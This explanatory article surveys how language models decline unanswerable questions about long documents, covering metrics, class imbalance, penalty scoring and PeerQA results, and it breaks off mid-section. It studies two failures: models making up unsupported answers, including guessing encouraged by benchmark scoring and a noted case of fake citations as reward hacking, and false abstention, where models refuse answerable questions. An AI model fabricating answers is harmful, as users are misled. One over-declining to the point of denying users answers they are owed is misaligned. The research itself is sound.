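# Abstention by language models on unanswerable questions about long documents

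## What it means to answer from a text or to decline

In document question answering, a language model (a program that reads and writes text, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) receives a document and a question, and must answer from the document. If the document does not contain the answer, the model should say so, which researchers call abstention. People depend on abstention whenever they ask a chatbot about a contract or a set of accounts. If the chatbot makes up an answer instead, they can catch the error only by searching the document themselves, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

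Here, whether a question is answerable depends on the document it is asked about. Suppose page 19 of a water company's 30-page annual report states that the company replaced 41 kilometres of pipe in 2025. The question "How many kilometres of pipe did the company replace in 2025?" is then answerable. "How many kilometres of pipe will the company replace in 2026?" is unanswerable, because the report gives only a budget for 2026 and no length. It remains unanswerable from this report even if an engineer at the company knows the answer or next year's report includes it. A model that replies "41", or that works out a length from the budget, gives an unsupported answer even if the number later turns out to be right.

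### How the text reaches the model

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context is all the text in front of it when it answers, and its context window is the most tokens it can take. A 30-page report runs to roughly 20,000 tokens. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, put the typical limit of the models then in common use at 512 or 1,024 tokens. Their dataset, QASPER, holds 5,049 questions about 1,585 research papers on language processing, and they needed a special model with room for 16,000 tokens to fit 99% of the papers in whole. The longest QASPER prompt in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) was about 30,000 tokens, which today's leading models can easily take.

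Two common ways to supply the report are full-text input and top-k retrieval. Full-text input gives the model all 30 pages. In top-k retrieval, a search component splits the report into passages, ranks them by relevance to the question and gives the model only the top k, often five or ten. Retrieval takes less compute, but the selected passages may not include page 19.

Researchers check whether a search component found the right text by comparing its results with gold evidence, the passages that human annotators marked as containing the answer. QASPER's annotators picked the smallest set of paragraphs, tables or figures needed to answer each question. Of the answers that needed only text, 55.5% required more than one paragraph, so a search component can easily find some of the evidence and miss the rest.

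### Five outcomes

A reply can turn out in five ways.

| The document | The model's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| contains the answer | gives that answer | right answer |
| contains the answer | gives another answer | wrong answer |
| contains the answer | declines | false abstention |
| does not contain the answer | declines | abstention |
| does not contain the answer | gives an answer | unsupported answer |

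Few studies distinguish all five. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, sorts its questions into just two classes, answerable and unanswerable, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* points out. A test that scores only this division measures whether the model attempted an answer when it should have. If a model answers that the water company replaced 14 kilometres of pipe in 2025, the test counts a success even if the figure is wrong, because the question was answerable. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, scored reading systems this way, counting any answer as a prediction of "answerable". That was reasonable, since they wanted to isolate the decision to answer, but a system can score well on this measure while giving many wrong answers.

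Other studies merge different cells. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) starts from a count that treats a false abstention and an answer that fails to match the reference as the same error, then separates the two. Separating them is useful because a model that abstains too often needs to answer more questions, while a model that misreads the document needs to read more accurately.

Some evidence also suggests that the two failures have different sources. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates questions that a model answers correctly, answerable questions that it gets wrong, and unanswerable questions. Most abstention methods measure how uncertain the model is about its answer, but in five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, telling answerable from unanswerable questions required a different signal. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models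 to state whether a question lacked an answer or was too hard for them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 69.8 out of 100 at recognising the flawed questions in the knowledge tasks and 4.0 at recognising its own limits. They supplied no documents, so their scores do not carry over to the water company's report, but models probably also confuse an answer that is missing from a document with one they failed to find. A model that overlooked page 19 and a model that correctly found nothing will both reply that the answer is not in the report.

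### The document and the passages

Studies often don't distinguish between whether a document contains the answer and whether the passages given to the model contain it. The two are equivalent when the model receives the full text, but they can differ when it receives only retrieved passages. If the answer is on page 19 of a report and the search component misses that page, a model that declines is right about the five passages it received but wrong about the report. The user doesn't get the answer, but the fault lies with the search. Training the model to answer more readily in such cases would teach it to answer without evidence.

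Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. Applying the definition does not require knowing the correct answer, and a sufficient context can be mistaken. The definition is strict enough that "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. The context would be sufficient if it also included the fact that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, applied the definition to 115 hand-labelled cases with 93% accuracy.

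Joren and colleagues also found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Mostly the models had learned the answer in training; sometimes the question was yes-or-no, which gave them a fair chance of guessing correctly. So an answer can be unsupported by the passages without being false, and a study that checks answers only against a reference answer will miss the lack of support.

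Labelling every set of passages for sufficiency is expensive, but calling a context insufficient whenever it lacks the gold evidence produces many wrong labels. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this shortcut on 858 turns of conversation with four search methods. Of the contexts without gold evidence, 28% contained the answer under the weakest method and 72% under the strongest. For a question about why glucose meters detect only glucose, the search returned a document explaining that the enzyme in the meter reacts only with glucose. This was not the gold document, so scoring by these labels would reward a model for declining and penalise it for answering correctly.

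The 28% and 72% come from a language model acting as judge, which may have been too lenient. Kochergin and Konovalov address this concern well by testing a small model, Qwen3-4B, which answered 62% to 67% of the disputed cases correctly from the retrieved documents and 1% without them. That check did not include the strongest search method, but a blind audit using a model from another family showed the same decline in the shortcut's reliability across all four methods.

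Their collections, where near-copies are common, held between 16,000 and 121,000 documents. A single report is probably somewhat safer, but single documents also repeat information. Dasigi and colleagues note that papers often give the same information in a table and in the text. They told annotators to prefer the earlier of two equally good paragraphs, so the later one contains the answer but is not marked as gold evidence.

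Some recent work counts the two kinds of failure separately. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested 51 questions on a single document. With a search that matched passages by meaning, the evidence never reached the model in 13 failures, and the model declined an answerable question in another 11. Only five of the questions were unanswerable, too few to say much about abstention. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) shows why the separation is useful. Reranking the search results improved accuracy by 25.3% where the first search had missed the passage, but searching again changed almost nothing where the search had found the right passage and the fact was not in it.

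### Where unanswerable questions come from

Researchers obtain unanswerable questions in four ways, and a model's score depends heavily on which one they chose.

People can write unanswerable questions that look answerable. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to do this for SQuAD 2.0, the dataset that made the problem standard. Each question had to concern things in a given Wikipedia paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed whaling treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. Roughly half of the wrong answers that people and machines gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting one. But the crowdworkers also relied on a few tricks that a system can learn, such as swapping a name or date (21%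 of a sample) or using an antonym (20%).

Readers can also ask questions without knowing whether the text will answer them. QASPER's questioners saw only a paper's title and abstract, and 10.2% of their questions were unanswerable. The questions in PeerQA, a later dataset about scientific papers, come from peer reviewers. In Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia pages, about half the questions are unanswerable. Asai and Choi found that a leading system correctly judged whether a question was answerable 82.5% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 94.1% for a leading system on SQuAD 2.0.

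Natural questions are not necessarily harder, because the comparison mixes the origin of the question with the length of the text. Pages in Natural Questions average 131 paragraphs, while SQuAD 2.0 provides only one. Many natural questions are also easy to dismiss without reading the text. A classifier that saw only the question reached 72.7% on Natural Questions and 63.0% on SQuAD 2.0. People also disagree about which questions are answerable. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 78.9% of the time for Natural Questions, so a model's 82.5% looks better than it did at first.

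Programs can generate unanswerable questions. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues tried two methods, editing words in answerable questions and pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article. Their best system had F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, of 89.6 and 83.0 on the resulting tests, but only 67.6 on questions written by people. Researchers soon used neural networks to generate the questions. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) describes a 2019 system whose questions helped train a question-answering model that scored 83% on SQuAD 2.0. This suggests that generated questions are useful for training, but it is little evidence of how hard they are as a test. Current models can presumably write much subtler questions than the 2018 methods could.

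Finally, researchers can take an answerable question and delete the evidence. This takes little effort and yields matched pairs of the same question with and without its answer. The difficulty then depends on the text that remains. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) contrasts MuSiQue, where one of several supporting documents is removed and nothing marks the gap, with a version of HotpotQA in which misleading passages replace the evidence. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models declined 95.0% of the time when random passages replaced the evidence. When the replacements were passages on the right topic, found by three ordinary search methods, the rate fell to between 73.8% and 76.8%.

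Deleting the text that supports an answer may not make the question unanswerable. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses 53 puzzles from a linguistics olympiad, in which solvers infer the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In 46 of them, a question needed a word that appeared in only one example. When that example was removed and three frontier models were told to abstain if information was missing, they rarely abstained and often answered correctly. The models may have remembered the published puzzles or rebuilt the missing word from parts of other words. Majmudar and Filatova describe their criterion for unsolvability as approximate. Any test built by deletion needs a check that the answer cannot be inferred from the remaining text, or it will count sound inferences as unsupported answers.

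### From trained readers to prompted models

Systems that could decline existed before SQuAD 2.0. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) describes one that learned a score for "no answer" and could also apply a minimum confidence to every question. SQuAD 2.0 gave such systems a large, difficult shared test with 53,775 unanswerable questions. The systems of the time were trained readers, neural networks that learned from the dataset's examples to mark the stretch of text containing the answer.

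*BERT* (2018) sets out the method that became typical. The reader turns each token *i* of the paragraph into a list of numbers, *T*ᵢ, and a marker at the start of the input into another, *C*. Training produces two further lists, *S* for the start of an answer and *E* for its end. Multiplying these together gives every possible answer a score, and gives "no answer" a score of its own. The reader answers only if

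max (*S*·*T*ᵢ + *E*·*T*ⱼ) > *S*·*C* + *E*·*C* + τ

where the maximum runs over all stretches from token *i* to a later or equal token *j*. The last term, τ, is the no-answer threshold. Researchers choose it after training, by trying values on a separate set of questions and keeping the one with the best overall F1.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *U-Net*, varied the threshold at which their reader abstained. At 0.5, the reader did about equally well on answerable and unanswerable questions. Moving the threshold towards abstention raised scores on unanswerable questions but lowered them on answerable ones. The team settled on 0.7, partly because unanswerable questions made up a third of the training data but about half of the test. The threshold therefore reflected the make-up of the test as well as the reader's ability.

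These readers were poorly suited to long documents. In *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019) cut each page into overlapping windows, so their reader never processed a whole page at once. During training, they discarded most of the windows without an answer, to balance the number of windows with and without answers. According to *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023), readers trained on SQuAD 2.0 also performed poorly on text from other domains, even after the best of them had outscored people on the test itself.

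Prompted models are general-purpose and rely on an instruction such as "if the text does not contain the answer, say so" instead of training on the dataset. Unless researchers extract the model's internal probabilities, they have no τ to adjust and must control how readily the model declines through the wording of the instruction. Early results were bad. Sekharan and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which ChatGPT matched the reference exactly on 44.4% of questions in the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, and on 18.12% in SQuAD 2.0. In their own 2026 tests on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.66%. Training on the dataset still helps. It raised the open model Llama 3.3 70B from 71.39% to 94.24%.

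Prompted models also write answers in their own words instead of marking a stretch of text, so exact matching penalises good paraphrases, and researchers increasingly ask another language model to judge. The judge used by Sekharan and colleagues accepted over 90% of the answers that the two frontier models gave to supposedly unanswerable questions. Some of those labels must be wrong. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 unanswerable questions by hand, they found that 7 had answers. At that rate, about 350 questions in the 2026 sample would be mislabelled, and a strong model's apparent errors would tend to fall on them. But the remaining questions come with text designed to look like an answer, which can mislead a judge as easily as a reader. Sekharan and colleagues therefore treat the result as a disagreement with the labels, not as proof that the labels are wrong.

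A person can quickly settle a dispute over whether a single paragraph answers a question; Rajpurkar and colleagues asked their human checkers to spend a minute on each question. But someone has to read all 30 pages of a report to confirm that it never gives a length for 2026.

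## How class imbalance shapes precision, recall and accuracy

Test sets for long documents often contain far fewer unanswerable questions than answerable ones. About a tenth of QASPER's questions are unanswerable, and *PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) reports 112 unanswerable questions out of 579. This difference in numbers, called class imbalance, can change a published score severalfold even when the model stays the same, and it affects some measures much more than others.

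### The measures, on one invented model

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about long reports, and a model handles them like this.

| | Model declines | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Answerable | 320 | 480 | 800 |

The model's recall on unanswerable questions, *r*, is the share it declines, 140/200 = 0.70. Its false abstention rate, *f*, is the share of answerable questions it declines, 320/800 = 0.40. Its recall on answerable questions is the share it attempts, 1 − *f* = 0.60.

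Precision on unanswerable questions is the share of the model's abstentions that are correct. The model abstained 460 times, and 140 of those questions were unanswerable, so its precision is 0.30. This is bad for users, because when the model replies that the answer is not in the report, the answer is there about seven times in ten.

Accuracy is the share of all questions on which the model made the right decision, here (140 + 480)/1,000 = 0.62. All 480 attempts count as right decisions, whether or not the answers are correct.

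F1 combines the precision *P* and recall *R* of one class as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. The model's F1 is 0.42 for the unanswerable class. For the answerable class, precision is 480/540 = 0.89 and recall is 0.60, which gives an F1 of 0.72. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.57. Weighted F1 weights each class by its number of questions, so the answerable class counts for more and the result is 0.66. Some papers also report micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every question has one label, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) notes. Youden's J is *r* − *f*, or 0.30.

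A second model that never abstains is right on all 800 answerable questions and wrong on all 200 unanswerable ones, so its accuracy is 0.80 and its weighted F1 is 0.71. Both scores are higher than the first model's, although the second model cannot detect when an answer is missing. Macro-F1 and J reflect this failure better, since the second model scores only 0.44 on macro-F1 and 0 on J.

The first model is less accurate than a model that never abstains because its abstentions add 140 right decisions and remove 320. Abstaining raises accuracy only if precision is above 0.5, meaning that more than half of the abstentions are right. This is hard to achieve when unanswerable questions are rare.

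### Changing the mix

Let π be the share of unanswerable questions in a test of *N* questions. The model declines *r* of the π*N* unanswerable ones and *f* of the (1 − π)*N* answerable ones. Precision is the first number of abstentions divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels:

P = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The same relation is easier to read as odds. The odds that an abstention is right equal the odds that a question is unanswerable, π/(1 − π), multiplied by *r*/*f*. The model determines only *r*/*f*, which is 1.75 in the example, while the test's designers determine π. If a model abstains at random, *r* equals *f* and its precision is π, so the precision of 0.30 in the example should be compared with 0.20.

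Here is the first model again, with *r* and *f* fixed and only the mix of questions changed.

| Share unanswerable | Precision | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Accuracy if it never abstained | Macro-F1 if it never abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Precision falls by a factor of nearly eight. Accuracy barely moves because it is a weighted average of the two recalls, which are close in this example (0.70 and 0.60). Macro-F1 also falls, and at 5% the model that never abstains scores higher on it than the model that can partly tell the classes apart. Macro-F1 depends on the class mix because each class's F1 includes precision, even though people often choose it for treating the classes equally. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) makes this point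 about macro precision and suggests recalculating macro precision as if all classes were equally common.

J stays at 0.30 in every row. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains that recall and the false abstention rate are each calculated within one class, so the size of the other class cannot affect them. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which is about choosing language models as judges, recommends J for that reason. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, carries the same information because it equals (J + 1)/2.

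Precision is still useful. J describes the model, but users also need to know how far to trust an abstention, which precision measures. However, precision measured on a test where half the questions are unanswerable is of little use to someone whose own questions nearly always have an answer.

The table assumes that *r* and *f* stay constant when the mix changes. That is reasonable if someone removes unanswerable questions at random from one test, but much less so across two datasets, whose unanswerable questions may differ in difficulty as well as in number. Recall estimates are also less certain for a rare class. With 200 unanswerable questions, a measured recall of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and with 50 questions the margin is about 13 points.

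### Abstaining more readily, or telling the classes apart better

Researchers can make a model abstain more or less often by moving the threshold τ or rewording the instruction, but this doesn't make the model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Each setting gives a pair of values for *f* and *r*, and the pairs trace a curve from never declining, where both are 0, to always declining, where both are 1. A model that tells the two classes apart better has a higher curve, because it declines more of the unanswerable questions at the same false abstention rate.

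Suppose model A, the first model, has two other settings, and model B has a higher curve. The test again has 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions.

| | *r* | *f* | Precision | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never declines | 0 | 0 | none | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 |
| A, reluctant to decline | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| A, as before | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
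| A, quick to decline | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Always declines | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Making A abstain less often raises its precision, accuracy and macro-F1. A paper could present that as three improvements, but the model is no better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and it now misses 70% of the unanswerable ones. J falls in this case, but it also changes along the curve, so a higher J does not prove that the curve is better.

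Comparing both rates sometimes shows which model is better. B has the same false abstention rate as the reluctant A and twice its recall, so B is better at that setting. If a new model has a higher *r* and a higher *f*, one pair of rates from each model cannot show whether the curve moved. Researchers then need to test each model at several settings or obtain a "no answer" score for every question. The scores let them calculate the area under the curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random unanswerable question gets a higher score than a random answerable one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

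Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that claimed reductions in false answers often amount to moving along an existing curve. They write about models answering from memory, where the task is to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the problem has the same form with unanswerable questions. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

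Their simulated model was also well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues want researchers to publish the whole curve, because even AUROC doesn't show how many correct answers a model must withhold to reach a particular error rate.

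Scores on unanswerable questions alone have a cruder weakness, because a model that always declines gets a recall of 1. F1 on the unanswerable class includes precision, but always declining still earns 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of questions that are unanswerable. When half the questions are unanswerable, that is 0.67, the same score model A gets in its original setting. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on recall because the models' precision was generally high, but that reason holds only for a similar mix of questions.

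### Penalising wrong answers

A different remedy is to give right answers, abstentions and wrong answers different numbers of points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A wrong guess therefore scores no worse than abstaining, and a guess has some chance of earning a point, so abstaining is never the best policy, however unsure the model is. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose and train models, which Kalai and colleagues argue helps to explain why models still guess when unsure.

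Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is more than 0 exactly when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). So to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty must be

L = t / (1 − t)

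A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3, and 0.9 needs 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 0.75.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. It gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so the average gain from answering is *p* − *t*.

Suppose the invented models correctly answer 90% of the answerable questions they attempt, and every unsupported answer counts as wrong. Their total points on the original mix are as follows.

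| Penalty | Never declines | A, as before | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 432 | 0 |
| 1 | 440 | 324 | 0 |
| 3 | −120 | 108 | 0 |
| 9 | −1,800 | −540 | 0 |

Each policy scores best at some penalty, so choosing a penalty means judging how serious an error is. The best policy also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. When that share is 5% and the penalty is 3, never declining again scores higher, by 420 points to 297.

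*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the revised version in *Nature*) illustrates how accuracy can favor a model that rarely abstains. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions without documents. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini usually abstained. Even a penalty of one point per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini far ahead.

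They also tried a simple safeguard on four frontier models. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered accuracy for all four models, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. The result at a penalty of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model then picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

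Kalai and colleagues' argument only partly applies to document tests, because it assumes that abstaining always scores zero. A test with labelled unanswerable questions usually counts abstaining on them as correct. If a model assigns probability *q* to the document lacking the answer, abstaining scores *q* on average and answering scores at most 1 − *q*, so abstaining is better whenever *q* is above one half. But if few of the test's questions are unanswerable, a model that cannot distinguish them from answerable ones still scores best by answering everything.

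Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, show how little a rare class can affect accuracy. They asked three commercial retrieval systems 1,000 questions, three times each, using a document store that lacked the answers to 18 of the questions. A Gemini system had the highest accuracy, 96.8%, even though it answered in 98.1% of the trials on those 18 questions. Answering all of them instead of abstaining could lower its accuracy by at most 1.8 points. When the scoring applied a penalty of 4 to wrong answers and to unsupported answers that happened to be true, an OpenAI system with 94.8% accuracy moved into first place.

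The third system came from CustomGPT.ai, where all three of the paper's authors work. It declined 83.3% of the trials on the 18 unanswerable questions, more than either of the other systems, but came last on the penalised score because it also declined many answerable questions. Its published false abstention rate was about 10%, against 2% for the OpenAI system. It declined 11.1% of all trials, and only about one in seven of those abstentions was on an unanswerable question. With only 18 unanswerable questions, the difference in how often these two systems declined them could easily be due to chance.

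### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes too far in objecting that rewarding abstention cannot make a model abstain at the right times because language models have no mechanism for detecting that an answer lacks support. An AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 is well above chance, and when the question is about a document, the evidence is in the model's input. A milder version of the objection is sound, because changing the penalty changes which point on a model's curve is best, but a model with a poor curve will still do badly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without measuring them separately, so their analysis cannot show how much it would help to improve the scoring.

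It is also doubtful that models act on a stated penalty. The four frontier models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose, but Kalai and colleagues found that, without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by declining every question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the penalties grew.

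Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the threshold separately from the wording around it on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. So a rise in abstention under a stated penalty may be a response to the wording. Training may help, since *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to adapt to stated thresholds, after an earlier attempt by other researchers failed.

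Other critics doubt that anyone will want models that abstain more. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, thinks the change would raise costs and that frequent admissions of ignorance would drive users away. Yona and colleagues object to the forced choice between answering and abstaining, and would let a model give an uncertain answer labelled as uncertain. For questions about documents, a partial reply is often the most useful one, for example that the report gives a budget for 2026 but no length of pipe. Kalai and colleagues concede that their three outcomes are deliberately simple and that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

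### What a study should publish

A study can avoid most of these problems by reporting the number of questions in each class, the recall on each class, and, separately, how many of the attempted answers were correct. For the invented model A, these are 200 unanswerable and 800 answerable questions, recalls of 0.70 and 0.60 respectively, and 432 correct answers in 480 attempts.

Correctness on answerable questions should be reported both as a share of those the model attempts and as a share of all of them. Model A is right on 90% of the answerable questions it attempts but on only 54% of all answerable questions, and a model can raise the first figure while lowering the second by declining everything difficult. With the counts and both recalls, readers can also work out precision for their own mix of questions. For example, if a law firm expects one question in twenty to be unanswerable, about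 one in twelve of model A's abstentions would be right.

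## Expert-labelled questions about scientific papers: PeerQA

Baumgärtner and colleagues built PeerQA from questions that scientists raised in peer reviews, and they asked the people who wrote each paper to answer them. PeerQA is therefore one of the few abstention tests in which an expert on the document decided whether it contains the answer. But it is small, and some of its design choices make its scores hard to interpret.

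### From a review to a labelled question

Baumgärtner and colleagues began with 17,910 sentences from peer reviews that ended in a question mark. Many depended on the sentences before them, so a language model rewrote each as a self-contained question and split double questions in two. The team then discarded 30% of the results by hand, including rhetorical questions, questions about typos and questions that the rewriting had garbled. They emailed the papers' authors, who labelled 579 questions about 208 papers. Most of the papers are about machine learning or language processing, and about a tenth of the questions come from other fields, such as geoscience and public health. The papers average 11,723 tokens, a little over half the length of the water company's report.

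For each question, the paper's authors either highlighted the relevant sentences and wrote an answer, or marked the question as unanswerable. One reviewer asked whether the annotators of some test sets were native English speakers. The authors highlighted two passages and answered that all three annotators in the pilot and six of the nine in the main evaluation were native speakers. Another reviewer asked for the average length of two kinds of "chain" that a paper analysed, and the authors marked the question as unanswerable.

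The reviewers had read the submitted version, but the authors labelled the published one. A question is therefore answerable if the reviewer overlooked the answer or the authors added it while revising. It may be unanswerable because the authors replied to the reviewer in a letter without changing the paper. Either way, the question came from an expert who had read the paper, so a model can't easily dismiss it as off-topic. QASPER's questioners, by contrast, had seen only a title and abstract. Some answerable questions in PeerQA may be unusually easy, because the authors could have written the relevant passage specifically to answer them.

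Authors know their papers best, but they may wrongly believe that a paper answers a question because they know the answer themselves. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that some of the written answers contained information missing from the highlighted text. Authors may also have applied different standards. Among the test questions from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 12% are unanswerable for 2022 and 28% for 2023. This gap could come from disagreement about what counts as an answer, or from a few authors with several unanswerable questions each.

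The abstention test uses 495 of the 579 questions, of which 383 are answerable and 112 (22.6%) are unanswerable. Baumgärtner and colleagues left out 53 questions that had no highlighted evidence and were not marked unanswerable, and another 31 because the software that extracted text from the PDFs had lost the highlighted evidence. With this split, a model that never declines would score 0.77 on accuracy and 0.44 on macro-F1, and a model that declines at random would have a precision of 0.23.

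### Six ways to supply the paper

Each model received the paper in six ways. In the gold setting, it received only the paragraphs containing the highlighted evidence, which is possible only for answerable questions. In four settings, a search component called SPLADEv3 ranked the paper's paragraphs and passed on the top 10, 20, 50 or 100. In the last, it received the full text.

A paragraph averages 94 tokens, so the top 10 paragraphs total roughly 940 tokens and the top 100 roughly 9,400, which is about four fifths of an average paper. On average, the top 10 included about two thirds of the paragraphs the authors had highlighted.

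The prompt told the model to answer the question or reply "No Answer". Any other reply, even a wrong answer, counted as judging the question answerable.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and three open models: Mistral 7B, Command-R (34 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B. They ran Llama 3 with its original 8,000-token window and again with the window extended to 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) was the newest and strongest model in the group. The table gives results for three of the six settings, with Youden's J calculated from the two recalls.

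| Model | Context | Recall, answerable | Recall, unanswerable | Precision, unanswerable | Macro-F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | top 10 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| | top 50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| | full text | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | top 10 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| | top 50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| | full text | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
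| Mistral 7B | top 10 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| | top 50 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| | full text | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Command-R | top 10 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| | top 50 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| | full text | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B (32k) | top 10 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| | top 50 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
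| | full text | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

None of these models is good at the task. The best J is 0.26, and most of the precisions are not far above the 0.23 that random abstention would give. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe the models as biased towards either answering or abstaining. Mistral and Command-R usually answer, while the GPT and Llama models decline very often.

Mistral's results show that accuracy can be misleading. Given the full text, Mistral declined 17 of the 495 questions, and 7 of those 17 were unanswerable. Its accuracy of 0.77 was the highest that any model reached in the five settings that include unanswerable questions, but it would have made three more correct decisions by never declining. GPT-3.5, by contrast, declined 93 of the 112 unanswerable questions when given the full text, the most of the five models in the table, but only because it declined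 380 questions in all.

### Readiness to decline, or telling the questions apart

When GPT-3.5 was given the full text instead of the top 50, its recall on answerable questions fell from 0.56 to 0.25, while its recall on unanswerable ones rose from 0.57 to 0.83. J fell only from 0.13 to 0.08, which suggests that the model mostly became more likely to decline. But J can also change along a single ROC curve, when only the tendency to decline changes, so a more direct check is useful.

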